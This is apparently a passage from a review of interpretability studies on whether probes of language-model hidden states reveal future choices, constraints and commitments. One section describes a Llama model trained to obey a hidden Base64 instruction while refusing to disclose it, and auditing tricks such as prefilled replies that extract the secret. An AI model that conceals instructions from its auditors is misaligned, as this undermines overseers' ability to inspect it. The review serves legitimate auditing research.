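However, these scores come from states at the tokens where the model writes its answer. The signal in Qwen was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response. By the time a probe can read the choice clearly, a program could compare the answer with the two documents instead, which is how Assefa and Cho labelled most of their data.

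The steering results are more informative because steering began in the last tokens of the prompt. Without steering, Qwen followed Document 2 in 51.5% of 200 cases. Steering in one direction raised this to 74.7%, and steering in the other lowered it to 32.2%. A random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. Steering changed which source Gemma followed in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

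Whether the model will mention the conflict is a separate choice. When the prompt asked Qwen to report any disagreement, it did so in 35% of responses. A probe at layer 17 partly predicted this just before the response began, when there was no text to check. Its AUC was 0.77, which makes it weaker than the probe for the chosen document. Assefa and Cho also steered the model in 109 cases where it had stayed silent despite the request. They used two directions, one towards disclosure and one away from settling on a side, which made the model mention the conflict in 46 of those cases.

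### Programs that an agent has yet to write

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The runs contained 79,480 edits. After each edit, they checked four properties of the program:

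- whether it parses or compiles
- whether it passes all the tests for the task
- whether fewer tests fail than at the start
- whether a test that passed at the start now fails

Every token gets the labels of the latest edit. A linear probe uses the token's hidden state to predict a label for either the current program or the program *k* steps later. No task appears in both the training and test data.

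For the current program, the best probes predicted whether all tests pass with an AUC of 0.73 in Laguna and 0.83 in Qwen. Predictions about later programs were weaker. These are Laguna's approximate AUCs for passing all tests, from runs of at least 50 steps:

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents have a "programming horizon" of about 25 steps. Their only control was to train the probes on fully shuffled labels, which gave an AUC of 0.50. This can't rule out shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks any link between a shortcut and the labels. At least three shortcuts were available, and they didn't compare the probes with a text-only predictor.

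A probe would score higher just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, the program can't have fewer failing tests than at the start or any newly failing ones, so two of the four labels are always "no".

The program may also be unchanged 25 steps later, since Laguna's typical run had about 55 steps but only two edits on Verified and four on Pro. A probe could then appear to predict the later program when it is only reading the current one. Testing only cases where the program was edited between the two points would remove this problem.

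The remaining shortcut is that probes could predict outcomes from the kind of task. On Pro, which covers several programming languages, a probe on Laguna's first layer predicted whether the program would compile, with an AUC of 0.76, close to the best layer's 0.78. Compilation probes fell to near chance when Silva and colleagues applied them to the other benchmark, as we would expect if they had mainly learned which languages cause compilation errors. Probes for passing all tests transferred better, with AUCs of 0.65–0.78 at the best layers, but both benchmarks contain easy and hard tasks, so these probes may be detecting difficulty.

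Passing the tests is also an outcome rather than a choice, so even a perfect probe of this kind would only predict success and would not read a commitment.

### The next words and the next rhyme

In ordinary text, probes can read specific words only a short distance ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue passages from a large collection of mixed text, then trained linear probes to predict the token *k* positions later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a predictor that used only token frequencies.

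Planning further ahead can help a model write rhyming verse. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," for example, the model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui trained probes on the state at the line break to predict the rhyming word that the model would write, on average eight tokens later. These probes did far better than the eight-token probes on ordinary text. In the larger models, they also beat probes trained on the state after the first word of the second line, although that state is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

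The line break comes just after "fright", so its hidden state may simply contain a copy of the word to be rhymed. To test whether the models use that state, Ma and Rui replaced it with the line-break state from a prompt that ended in a different word, such as "fear", and checked which word the new line rhymed with.

| Model | Rhymes with the new word after swapping the line break | After swapping the last word |
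|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2% | 75% |

These rates come from swaps at all layers at once. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. In the other 13, the swap redirected the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Models such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B apparently attend to "fright" when they produce the rhyme, even though a probe can read the rhyme from the line break. Each rate comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for that to matter much.

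In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens. These heads carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break and accounted for about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer swap. Even there, the experiment shows that the model carries forward the rhyme the line must end on, but not that it has already picked "night".

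### Events in a story

Unlike most other studies, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with text. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 important events and labelled each by whether it changes a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world, or more than one of these.

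Linear probes at the end of each event predicted the labels of later events. The text-only predictors used the same kind of classifier on embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to summarize the meaning of the story so far. The scores are average precision, which is higher when events with a label are ranked above those without it. A predictor that ignores its input scores the base rate.

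| Model | Base rate | Best text-only predictor | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

These figures are for the next event. The probes beat predictions from the text alone in every model, but those predictions achieved 57–81% of the probes' improvement over the base rate. The probes also beat the base rate for at least the next four events in every model, but from the second event onwards they didn't reliably beat predictions from the text.

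The evidence for information beyond the text covers one event ahead, which typically begins only about 340 characters later. Without the text-only predictors for comparison, the horizon would seem to be four events or more. A better predictor, such as a strong language model that reads the story and guesses what comes next, could shrink the one-event horizon too.

Jung and colleagues also steered OLMo throughout each story along the probe's direction for relationship events. At a moderately high strength, steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. In Gemma, whose next events were the most readable, steering either way lowered the share, and the text often broke down. Finding a readable direction was therefore not enough to control the story.

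### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover whole paragraphs from a model's hidden states. They took the states of Llama 3.2 3B at the blank line between two paragraphs. In one method, they inserted these states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate program turns into text.

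They then compared the result with the paragraph the model had actually written, using the cosine similarity of embeddings.

| Method | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt, no hidden states | 0.20 |
| Inserted hidden states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the hidden states | 0.55 |
| Model rereads the full text and writes again | 0.82 |

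The hidden states thus revealed about as much as the first five tokens, mostly the subject. With the linear map, 76% of the decoded paragraphs were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but the outlines kept few details. The prompt normally names the subject, so this is weak evidence of a plan.

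In Gemma 2 9B, they inserted states from tokens around the break between two paragraphs on different topics. The generated text's average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for states from before the break, 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it. The jump suggests that the model turns to the next topic only when it reaches it, but the method probably exaggerates the jump, because a state from the middle of a sentence makes the model finish that sentence first, even if the state also contains information about the next paragraph.

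### Secrets that a model says it has chosen

If a model says "I've thought of a number", the text doesn't reveal which one, so a probe could in principle detect a choice that no reader could. But there is little sign that such a choice exists. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly choose one of ten items and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each question, they asked for the secret in a separate copy of the conversation. GPT-4o named a different number than on the previous turn in 43% of turns. For every model they tested, the reported secret changed at least once in 94–100% of conversations.

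Another test is to ask the model "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, each in a fresh copy of the same conversation. If the model has chosen a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" across these questions should add up to one. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran this test on 17 models, and most of them answered "no" to almost every question.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that sees only the public conversation can't keep a secret. The proof uses two secrets that fit the same conversation but require different replies to the next guess. The model gets the same input in both cases, so it can't reply correctly in both. This rules out keeping a secret drawn at random outside the text, but not a choice that follows from the text. A program that always picked "apple" would play consistently without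 revealing the word, and a language model could likewise encode a word in its hidden states at its first reply and use it when generating later tokens.

In tests by Baldelli and colleagues, ordinary chat models failed to hold on to a secret regardless of size, while models that kept their private reasoning between turns could do so. All three studies judged the models by their replies without probing hidden states, so they don't show whether a state could contain a choice that the model fails to report. Such a choice would not be a commitment in the sense used here if it didn't guide the replies.

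### How far ahead are choices readable?

The distances can't be compared directly, since one study counts tokens and another counts events or steps. Still, the choices that probes can read furthest ahead tend to be broad ones that the existing text already favours. A probe can predict hundreds of tokens early whether a model will call a tool, which is a yes-or-no choice that depends heavily on the request. Probes can read the subject of a paragraph or the type of a coming event at moderate distances. They can't read exact words in ordinary text even eight tokens ahead, and Xu and colleagues found a similarly short range for answers that a model has to work out step by step.

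*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion without training probes to predict a label. The study compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, then measured how much knowing the codes for the prompt reduces uncertainty about the codes for later text (their mutual information). In path-finding tasks, which require looking ahead, the states before the output contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the information was mostly about the next token and those close to it.

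They also found that the hidden states keep information about correct continuations that the model doesn't write. If a maze has two valid routes, a probe may be able to read both before the first move. Detecting one route shows only that it is an option, so predicting which one the model will take requires comparing the two.

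## Do hidden states encode the constraints an output must satisfy?

Suppose a user asks for a sentence that contains the word "head". There are three separate questions: whether the model's hidden states encode this constraint, whether they encode if the sentence has met it so far, and whether the model uses this information. Even if a probe can read both the constraint and its status, the model may not use them and may finish the sentence without the word. Some studies measure one of these things and draw conclusions about another.

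### Counting the required words

In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) examined whether hidden states encode if a constraint has been met so far. They asked four small open models for sentences containing up to five given keywords, labelled each token with the number of keywords used up to that point, and trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict this number. For the keywords "head", "shave", "chair" and "sit", one response is "She sat in the chair and he shaved her head." The label starts at 0 and rises by one at each of "sat", "chair", "shaved" and "head".

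The probe's predictions correlated with the labels at 0.85–0.90 and were off by 0.5–0.7 keywords on average. Chen and Wan suggest that the models may track how much of the constraint they have completed.

But the count can only rise as the sentence grows, so a probe could score well by detecting how much of the sentence the model has written. In the example, the token positions, numbered 0 to 10, have a correlation of 0.97 with the labels. The correlation would be lower across sentences of different lengths, but Chen and Wan report no comparison with position or any other text-only predictor. The keywords and the unfinished sentence are both in the text, so a program can compute the count exactly without a probe.

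Another of Chen and Wan's experiments bears on whether the models act on the constraint. While writing, the models relied much more on the sentence so far than on the keywords in the instruction. When Chen and Wan raised the keywords' attention scores, the share of sentences that met the constraint rose from 82% to 89% in Llama 2 7B and from 80% to 89% in Mistral 7B. At least some of the failures therefore came from too little attention to a constraint written in the prompt.

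### Predicting whether an answer will meet a constraint

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, predicted failures from attention instead. They describe a question as a set of constraints, each consisting of some tokens in the prompt, C_k, and a test, V_k, which returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if not. "A word that starts with *e* and ends with *t*" has two constraints, and an answer is correct if it passes both tests. Their SAT Probe estimates

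P(V_k = 1) = sigmoid(w·A_k + b)

where A_k lists, for every attention head in every layer, the largest attention weight from the last token to any token of constraint k. For several constraints, the probe multiplies the probabilities. If it gives 0.9 for the first letter and 0.6 for the last, the whole answer gets 0.54.

On more than 40,000 prompts for Llama 2 models, SAT Probe predicted errors about as well as the model's confidence in its answer, and combining the two usually worked best. SAT Probe can also identify which constraint is likely to fail, whereas the model's confidence is a single number for the whole answer. In the two smaller models, the attention weights from the earlier layers were often enough to predict a failure. Stopping at those layers saved half the computing time on failed answers for most datasets.

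Many of these constraints are ordinary facts, such as the year a basketball player was born, so predicting whether an answer satisfies the constraint is the same as predicting whether it is correct. Attention to the player's name also reflected how well known the player is, and the models answer questions about famous players more accurately. Fame alone predicted errors less well than SAT Probe did, so it doesn't explain the whole result. A bigger limitation here is that someone has to mark which tokens state the constraint. In the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash, no tokens state that the car has to be there.

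*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2024) trains linear probes to separate hidden states that lead to compliant responses from those that lead to failures. The resulting direction predicts compliance on new tasks but not on new types of instruction. If it encoded whether the model will comply in general, it should work on new types too, so it probably reflects something narrower about the instructions the probes were trained on. Later work has split such directions into smaller parts. *SAIF* (2025), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to instruction following and then steers the model with them.

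### Four versions of the car-wash question

All of these probes predict whether the model will succeed, but they don't explain why it fails. The model may not have registered that a constraint applies, or it may have registered the constraint but answered as if it didn't apply. *BrainBench* (2026) favours the second explanation, based only on the answers models gave. The models averaged 40% on its questions about unstated physical constraints, and the paper says that they "know" cars must be present at a car wash but don't activate this knowledge.

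Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested the idea on hidden states. They wrote four versions of each of 100 everyday scenarios. For the car wash, the versions could read as follows (the added sentences in the last two are invented here):

| Version | Prompt | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Active | I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Drive |
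| Removed | I want to buy a gift card at the car wash, which is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk |
| Explicit | The Active prompt plus "The car has to be at the car wash." | Drive |
| Salience control | The Active prompt plus "The car wash has a new blue sign." | Drive |

The last version adds an irrelevant sentence to test whether added text helps merely by drawing attention to the car wash. The irrelevant sentence did not help Qwen3-14B, which was right on 69% of these prompts, compared with 76% of the Active prompts and 94% of the Explicit ones. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B were almost identical.

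Li and colleagues then set four conditions, with thresholds chosen in advance:

- *Knowledge*: a linear probe on the prompt's last token distinguishes Active from Removed prompts with at least 80% accuracy.
- *Symmetry*: the probe's accuracy on the two versions differs by no more than 5 percentage points.
- *Routing*: the probe's output has a correlation of at least 0.30 with the model's lead for the correct answer, which is log P(correct) − log P(shortcut). The shortcut is the answer suggested by the obvious cue, here the short distance.
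- *Repair*: replacing the last token's state in the Active prompt with the state from the Explicit prompt raises this lead by more than 1 nat. The same replacement in the Removed prompt changes it by at most 1 nat.

A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so a rise of 1 nat multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 2.7. If a model meets every condition except routing, Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint is present in its hidden states but doesn't reliably reach the decision.

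| Measure | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for the probe | 27 | 20 |
| Probe accuracy (chance is 50%) | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Difference between versions | 1.1 points | 2.4 points |
| Correlation with the lead | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Change in the lead, Active | +6.38 nats | −0.07 nats |
| Change in the lead, Removed | −0.84 nats | +0.03 nats |

A change of 6.38 nats multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 590, while a change of −0.07 leaves them almost unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore describe GPT-OSS-20B as a textbook case of a model that has the constraint in its hidden states but doesn't use it. They say the constraint in Qwen3-14B influences the decision only weakly but can be made effective.

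### Does the probe read the constraint or the wording?

The label "Removed" describes how someone edited the prompt. A probe could predict it from wording that such edits tend to produce, even if the model has not computed whether the car needs to be there. Li and colleagues kept all versions of a scenario on the same side of the train-test split, which prevents the probe from memorizing a particular scenario, but it can still learn wording patterns that recur across scenarios.

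There is good reason to suspect such habits. The scenarios come from an earlier benchmark, HOB. In *The Model Says Walk*, the same group, Li and colleagues, checked 100 of HOB's pairs and found that only four differed by a minimal edit. The two versions differed in length by about ten words on average.

The results at different layers also suggest that the GPT-OSS-20B probe relies largely on which words are present. It was already 82% accurate at layer 2 of 24, where we would expect the hidden state to reflect mostly that information, and only six points more accurate at its best layer. In Qwen3-14B, probe accuracy rose from 80% at layer 3 to 94.5% at layer 27, so more of it could come from information about the situation that the model computes in later layers.

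A text-only predictor trained on the same prompts would show how well the wording alone predicts the constraint, but the study doesn't include one. The symmetry condition doesn't help, because a probe that detects wording could be equally accurate on both versions. A better test would use the new pairs from *The Model Says Walk*, which differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, since a person can carry a lamp. A probe that detects the constraint should still work on such pairs, while a predictor that relies on typical signs of editing should fail.

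The wording also seems to affect how the models answer. On the HOB scenarios, GPT-OSS-120B mostly erred by missing constraints, with mistakes on 31% of Active prompts and 13% of Removed ones. The pattern reversed on the new pairs, where the model missed the constraint in 13% of trials and applied it needlessly in 24%. The new test also used fixed answer options, which may explain part of the change.

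### Does the model use the constraint?

Low routing scores are weak evidence that it does not. The lead measures how much the model favours the *correct* answer, which is "drive" in one version and "walk" in the other. A perfect model would have a large lead in both, whether the probe's output is high or low, so the correlation between the lead and the probe's output across both versions would be close to zero. Li and colleagues don't say whether they combined the versions.

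The repair result for Qwen3-14B is striking but hard to interpret. The replacement copies the last token's whole state two-thirds of the way through the network. By then, the state may already contain the decision to drive, since the model answers 94% of the Explicit prompts correctly. In that case, the experiment would show that copying a correct answer produces a correct answer. The small change in the Removed prompts counts against this explanation, because copying "drive" into the gift-card question should do a lot of harm. But the average of −0.84 nats could also come from large changes in opposite directions that partly cancel. Li and colleagues mention a control with states from the wrong scenarios, which could help settle this, but they report no result for it.

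For GPT-OSS-20B, the most likely problem is that the researchers measured the lead too early. This model normally reasons before it answers, but they measured its lead at the end of the prompt. On the Removed prompts, the average lead was only 0.05 nats, which is nearly even odds, yet the model answered 87% of them correctly. The early lead is evidently a poor predictor of the eventual decision, so a replacement that leaves the lead unchanged doesn't show that the constraint has no effect on the decision. The model does better when the prompt states the constraint, which suggests that it can use the constraint.

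In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues found more direct evidence that models use the constraint, though often too weakly. They asked seven open models, including both of the models above, about a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and about a coffee shop at the same distances. The preference for walking is

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

If the constraint decided the matter, s would be negative at every distance for the car wash, because the car has to be there however close it is. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations:

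s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 nats. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving at short distances. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only 0.9 nats, so a shift of −2.5 nats made driving the more likely answer. The other six models favoured walking more strongly and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

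The car-wash question also mentions a car, which could favour "drive" by itself, so the shift doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. Still, the pattern is more consistent with a model that weighs the constraint against the short distance than with one that ignores the constraint.

Prompting doesn't reliably fix the problem. In the study with hidden states, Li and colleagues prompted ten models to reason step by step, list preconditions, break down the goal or imagine that the obvious resource was missing. Accuracy on the Active prompts rose by an average of 1–4 percentage points, depending on the strategy, but accuracy on the Removed prompts fell by roughly 40 points. They explain that the prompts make models mention the constraint whether or not it applies.

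The size of that fall is doubtful. In a related test that varied thinking time, DeepSeek-R1 got 17–20% of the Removed prompts right, compared with 76% in the main test. But the thinking-time setting has no effect on this model, so something else must have changed. The same table lists an accuracy of −0.02 for another model, which is impossible. *The Model Says Walk* suggests a possible cause. When a language model used as a grader was told the constraint, it marked nearly all correct answers to Removed prompts as wrong. With fixed answer options and a simple program to read the choice, only one of twelve comparisons showed that a prompt made the models better at telling when the constraint applied. The prompts therefore seem to help little, but the evidence that they do great harm is weak.

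### Ingredients that a model has learned to avoid

A requirement can also come from training, even if nothing in the prompt indicates it. Agarwal used two methods to teach Llama 3.1 8B to avoid the five ingredients. The first trained the model to imitate its own recipes after a program had replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. The second gave the model a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients that its recipe left out. Agarwal then asked the model about 100 new dishes.

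| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Includes a banned ingredient when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients listed as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Names one after being told that it was trained to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Both methods produced a model that usually followed the ban but was worse at listing the banned ingredients. Agarwal attributes this to training that taught the model to suppress certain words, whoever the question is about. The second row supports this, because a professional chef isn't subject to the ban. Agarwal's explanation also helps explain the fall in the third row, since a model that avoids writing "garlic" will have trouble listing it.

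The untrained model had no knowledge of a ban, so its scores in the last two rows only reflect naming ingredients that a traditional recipe might contain and the model might leave out. The maximum of five is also unrealistic for a single dish, since few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients. Even so, the trained models' scores are close to zero, so asking them what they avoid would have been a poor way to discover the ban.

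Two attempts to preserve this ability failed. Agarwal added 20 examples in which the model lists all five banned ingredients, but the score in the third row stayed at 0.16. In another run, the model was rewarded for avoiding the ingredients when speaking for itself and for including them when describing a chef. It included them almost everywhere, and only about 3% of its answers left out all five.

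### How the baseline changes the result

Agarwal's best probe for predicting which ingredients a recipe would leave out was a small neural network at layer 24, which was 83.8% accurate. Asking the model which ingredients it would personally use was more accurate, at 87.8%.

The table compares these results with the two baselines from the first section, which guess the most common label overall (65.0%) or for each ingredient (77.4%).

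| Predictor | Accuracy | Compared with 65.0% | Compared with 77.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, layer 8 | 77.4% | +12.4 | 0.0 |
| Small network, layer 24 | 83.8% | +18.8 | +6.4 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 68.4% | +3.4 | −9.0 |
| The model's own answer | 87.8% | +22.8 | +10.4 |

With the stronger baseline, the last-layer probe is worse than guessing, and almost all of the layer-24 probe's advantage comes from soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal points out that these ingredients vary most in relevance between dishes. A Scandinavian salmon recipe contains no soy sauce whether or not anyone has banned it, so the probe may be detecting the cuisine. With the weaker baseline, every probe appears to detect the constraint, so using that baseline alone could suggest that the model encodes a ban it can't report.

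The recipes used to test the probes left out garlic for only 19% of the dishes. But when Agarwal asked the trained models for recipes in the ordinary way, 94–96% of the recipes contained none of the five banned ingredients, so at least that many left out garlic. The probed recipes therefore seem to come from a model that didn't follow the ban, perhaps the untrained one. If so, neither the probe's 83.8% nor the model's own 87.8% is evidence for or against a learned constraint.

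A model that did follow the ban would be hard to probe for a different reason, because it would leave out garlic almost every time and a probe would have little variation to learn from. Researchers would need to find cases where the model would have used garlic without the ban, or to compare the trained and untrained models. Agarwal proposes switching to computer code and banning an outdated library function. A program could then check whether a task calls for the function and whether the model used it, so nobody would have to judge what belongs in a recipe.

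### A secret instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a constraint that a model follows but refuses to reveal. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on ordinary questions accompanied by a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. When the instruction was "deliver your message as a telegram", the model wrote in capitals and put "STOP" between sentences to answer a question about the first smartphones. They used further examples to train it never to decode or reveal the instruction.

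A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, then acted as an auditor and had to guess the instruction. It had five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the best of them from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning. In one test, the auditor saw the model's reply to an ordinary question. In the other, it saw the reply to a question that tried to make the model reveal its secret. In some runs, it also received information from a middle layer:

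- *Logit lens*: the words that the model's output layer would produce from the hidden state.
- *Similar tokens*: the vocabulary entries whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the hidden state.
- *Sparse autoencoder*: the most informative active features, either as written descriptions or as their most similar tokens.

| What the auditor receives | Ordinary question | Direct question |
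|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Also logit-lens words | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Also similar tokens | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Also feature descriptions | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| Also feature tokens | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Also a reply that begins "My secret is:" | not tested | 95.9 |
| Also text the model writes as the user | not tested | 96.8 |

The best internal reading roughly doubled the score on ordinary questions and quadrupled it on direct ones. Cywiński and colleagues also took the same kind of reading from the original model, before it was trained to follow encoded instructions. The similar tokens from that reading raised the score on ordinary questions only from 23.7 to 27.4. Most of the gain therefore depends on the training, although the original model could already decode some Base64.

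Asking the model for its secret failed, but two methods that need no access to hidden states worked far better than any method that read them. Cywiński and colleagues first wrote the beginning of the model's reply, and the model completed it with the instruction. They also had the model continue the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret apparently had less effect. Both methods require more control than an ordinary chat window offers, because someone has to write part of the model's reply or let the model write the user's message.

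The setting is also artificially difficult for the auditor, because Cywiński and colleagues chose one that can't decode Base64. The secret instruction is in the prompt, and a program could decode it instantly. The scores are therefore most relevant when a model understands a code that nobody else does, and even then the tricks would be worth trying first.

Internal readings also depend on whether the model is using the secret at that moment. In another of their experiments, a model gave hints about a secret word it had learned, such as "gold", and the logit lens raised the share of correct guesses from 42% to 84%. When asked directly for the word, the model could refuse without using it, and the same method raised the share only from 1% to 4%. A probe may likewise fail to detect a constraint at tokens where the constraint doesn't matter, even if the model follows it elsewhere.

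## Can commitments be written out as constraints and checked for contradictions?

If a probe indicates that a model has settled on option B, a program can check a draft against that commitment. But commitments can conflict with each other, even when each looks reasonable by itself. To find these conflicts, a program needs the commitments as explicit statements and a way to test whether they can all be true together. Researchers have built such programs for commitments taken from a model's text. Most of the parts exist for commitments read from hidden states, but nobody seems to have combined them.

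### From answers to logical statements

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, give a model some premises, such as the rules for booking rooms, and about five related questions. For each question, the model labels a statement as *entailed* (the premises prove it), *contradicted* (they disprove it) or *unknown* (they do neither). Each answer then goes through up to four steps:

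1. *Extract.* The model rewrites its answer as a logical statement. For "entailed" this is the statement itself, and for "contradicted" it is the negation. "Unknown" adds nothing.
2. *Check.* A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical statements can all be true, tests the premises together with all the answers so far.
3. *Locate.* If they can't all be true, the solver returns an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the answers that already conflicts with the premises.
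4. *Repair.* The model sees the core and proposes a revision. The program prefers revisions that withdraw the fewest earlier answers. After two failed attempts, it changes the latest answer to "unknown".

The solver tests the *belief state*

B_t = φ(P) ∧ ψ_1 ∧ ψ_2 ∧ ... ∧ ψ_t

where φ(P) is a formal version of the premises, ψ_i is the statement extracted from answer i, and ∧ means "and". Answer t causes a contradiction if B_(t−1) can be true and B_t can't.

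In one example, a model answers "entailed" when asked whether meetings A and B can overlap (O), and again when asked whether all overlaps respect the capacity of Room 1 (C). An overlap would exceed the capacity, so the premises imply O → ¬C ("if O, then not C"). After the first answer, (O → ¬C) ∧ O can still be true, as long as C is false. The second answer adds C, and the three can't all be true. The core is {O, C}, and withdrawing either statement removes the conflict.

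Salla and colleagues describe a repair that changes the answer about overlapping to "unknown". Under their rule, the program should first try changing the later answer, because that withdraws no earlier one. The core doesn't show which answer is wrong. Here the solver could determine this without the model, because a statement follows from the premises exactly when the premises and its negation can't all be true together. The procedure is therefore most useful when the premises are only partly formalized.

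### What the check improves

The benchmark has 390 sets of premises, which cover relations, timing, policy rules and cases with missing information. Salla and colleagues tested eight open models, five of them with every method. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Method | Accuracy | Sets of answers without contradictions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
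| Chain of thought | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 attempts | 0.86 | 0.63 | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.55 |

The score's rise from 0.56 to 0.94 is large, but the program removes exactly the contradictions that the score counts. Accuracy is a more independent test, and the full method's accuracy is only one point higher than that of chain of thought.

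By the rules above, the score should reach 1.00, because changing the latest answer to "unknown" restores the previous belief state, which had no contradiction. Salla and colleagues say that the program gives up when a repair would withdraw more than three earlier answers, but changing the latest answer to "unknown" would work there too. They report a second set of figures for DeepSeek-R1, in which the score rises from 0.62 to 0.97 and accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. They don't explain why the two sets differ.

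Extraction also adds errors. Two people judged about 93% of the extracted statements to be accurate. If the errors are independent, all five statements in a set are accurate only about 70% of the time (0.93⁵). Failed extractions are marked "unknown", which Salla and colleagues say prevents false verdicts of consistency. But removing a statement never makes the others harder to satisfy together, so this fallback can hide a contradiction.

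An extraction error can also create a contradiction that the model never expressed. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) addresses such errors when a model translates a whole problem into formal rules. If the solver finds no solution, the program returns a minimal set of conflicting rules (a minimal core) to the model, which compares it with the original problem and corrects the translation.

These methods all work from text. So does *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which uses a solver to check each written reasoning step and rewards the model for valid steps during training. The commitments that Salla and colleagues extract are therefore what the model wrote, and a conflict between two of them doesn't show that the model's hidden states encoded both at once.

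### A graph of beliefs

The idea of repairing a model's answers with a solver is older. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called REFLEX that also covers statements beyond the questions the model was originally asked. A statement counts as a belief if the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

For each possible answer to a question, REFLEX has the model write reasons that would imply it. It then checks whether the model rates each reason as true and whether the reasons imply the answer. Repeating this for the reasons produces a graph with more than 350 nodes per question on average. Each true-or-false rating and each implication has a confidence, which becomes the penalty for overriding it. A solver then searches for the true-or-false values with the lowest total penalty, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT.

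For example, the model labeled as true the statements that heating ice melts it and that melting ice leaves a puddle, but labeled as false the statement that heating ice leaves a puddle. Changing that last label to true was the repair with the lowest penalty, and it gave the correct answer. In another case, the model assigned high confidence to the statements that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver therefore changed a correct label on a statement about deltas to an incorrect one.

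On three sets of multiple-choice questions, REFLEX raised the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied from 86–88% to about 96%, while accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Salla and colleagues also found that consistency improved much more than accuracy. This happens because a solver can make other beliefs agree with a false belief held with high confidence as easily as with a true one.

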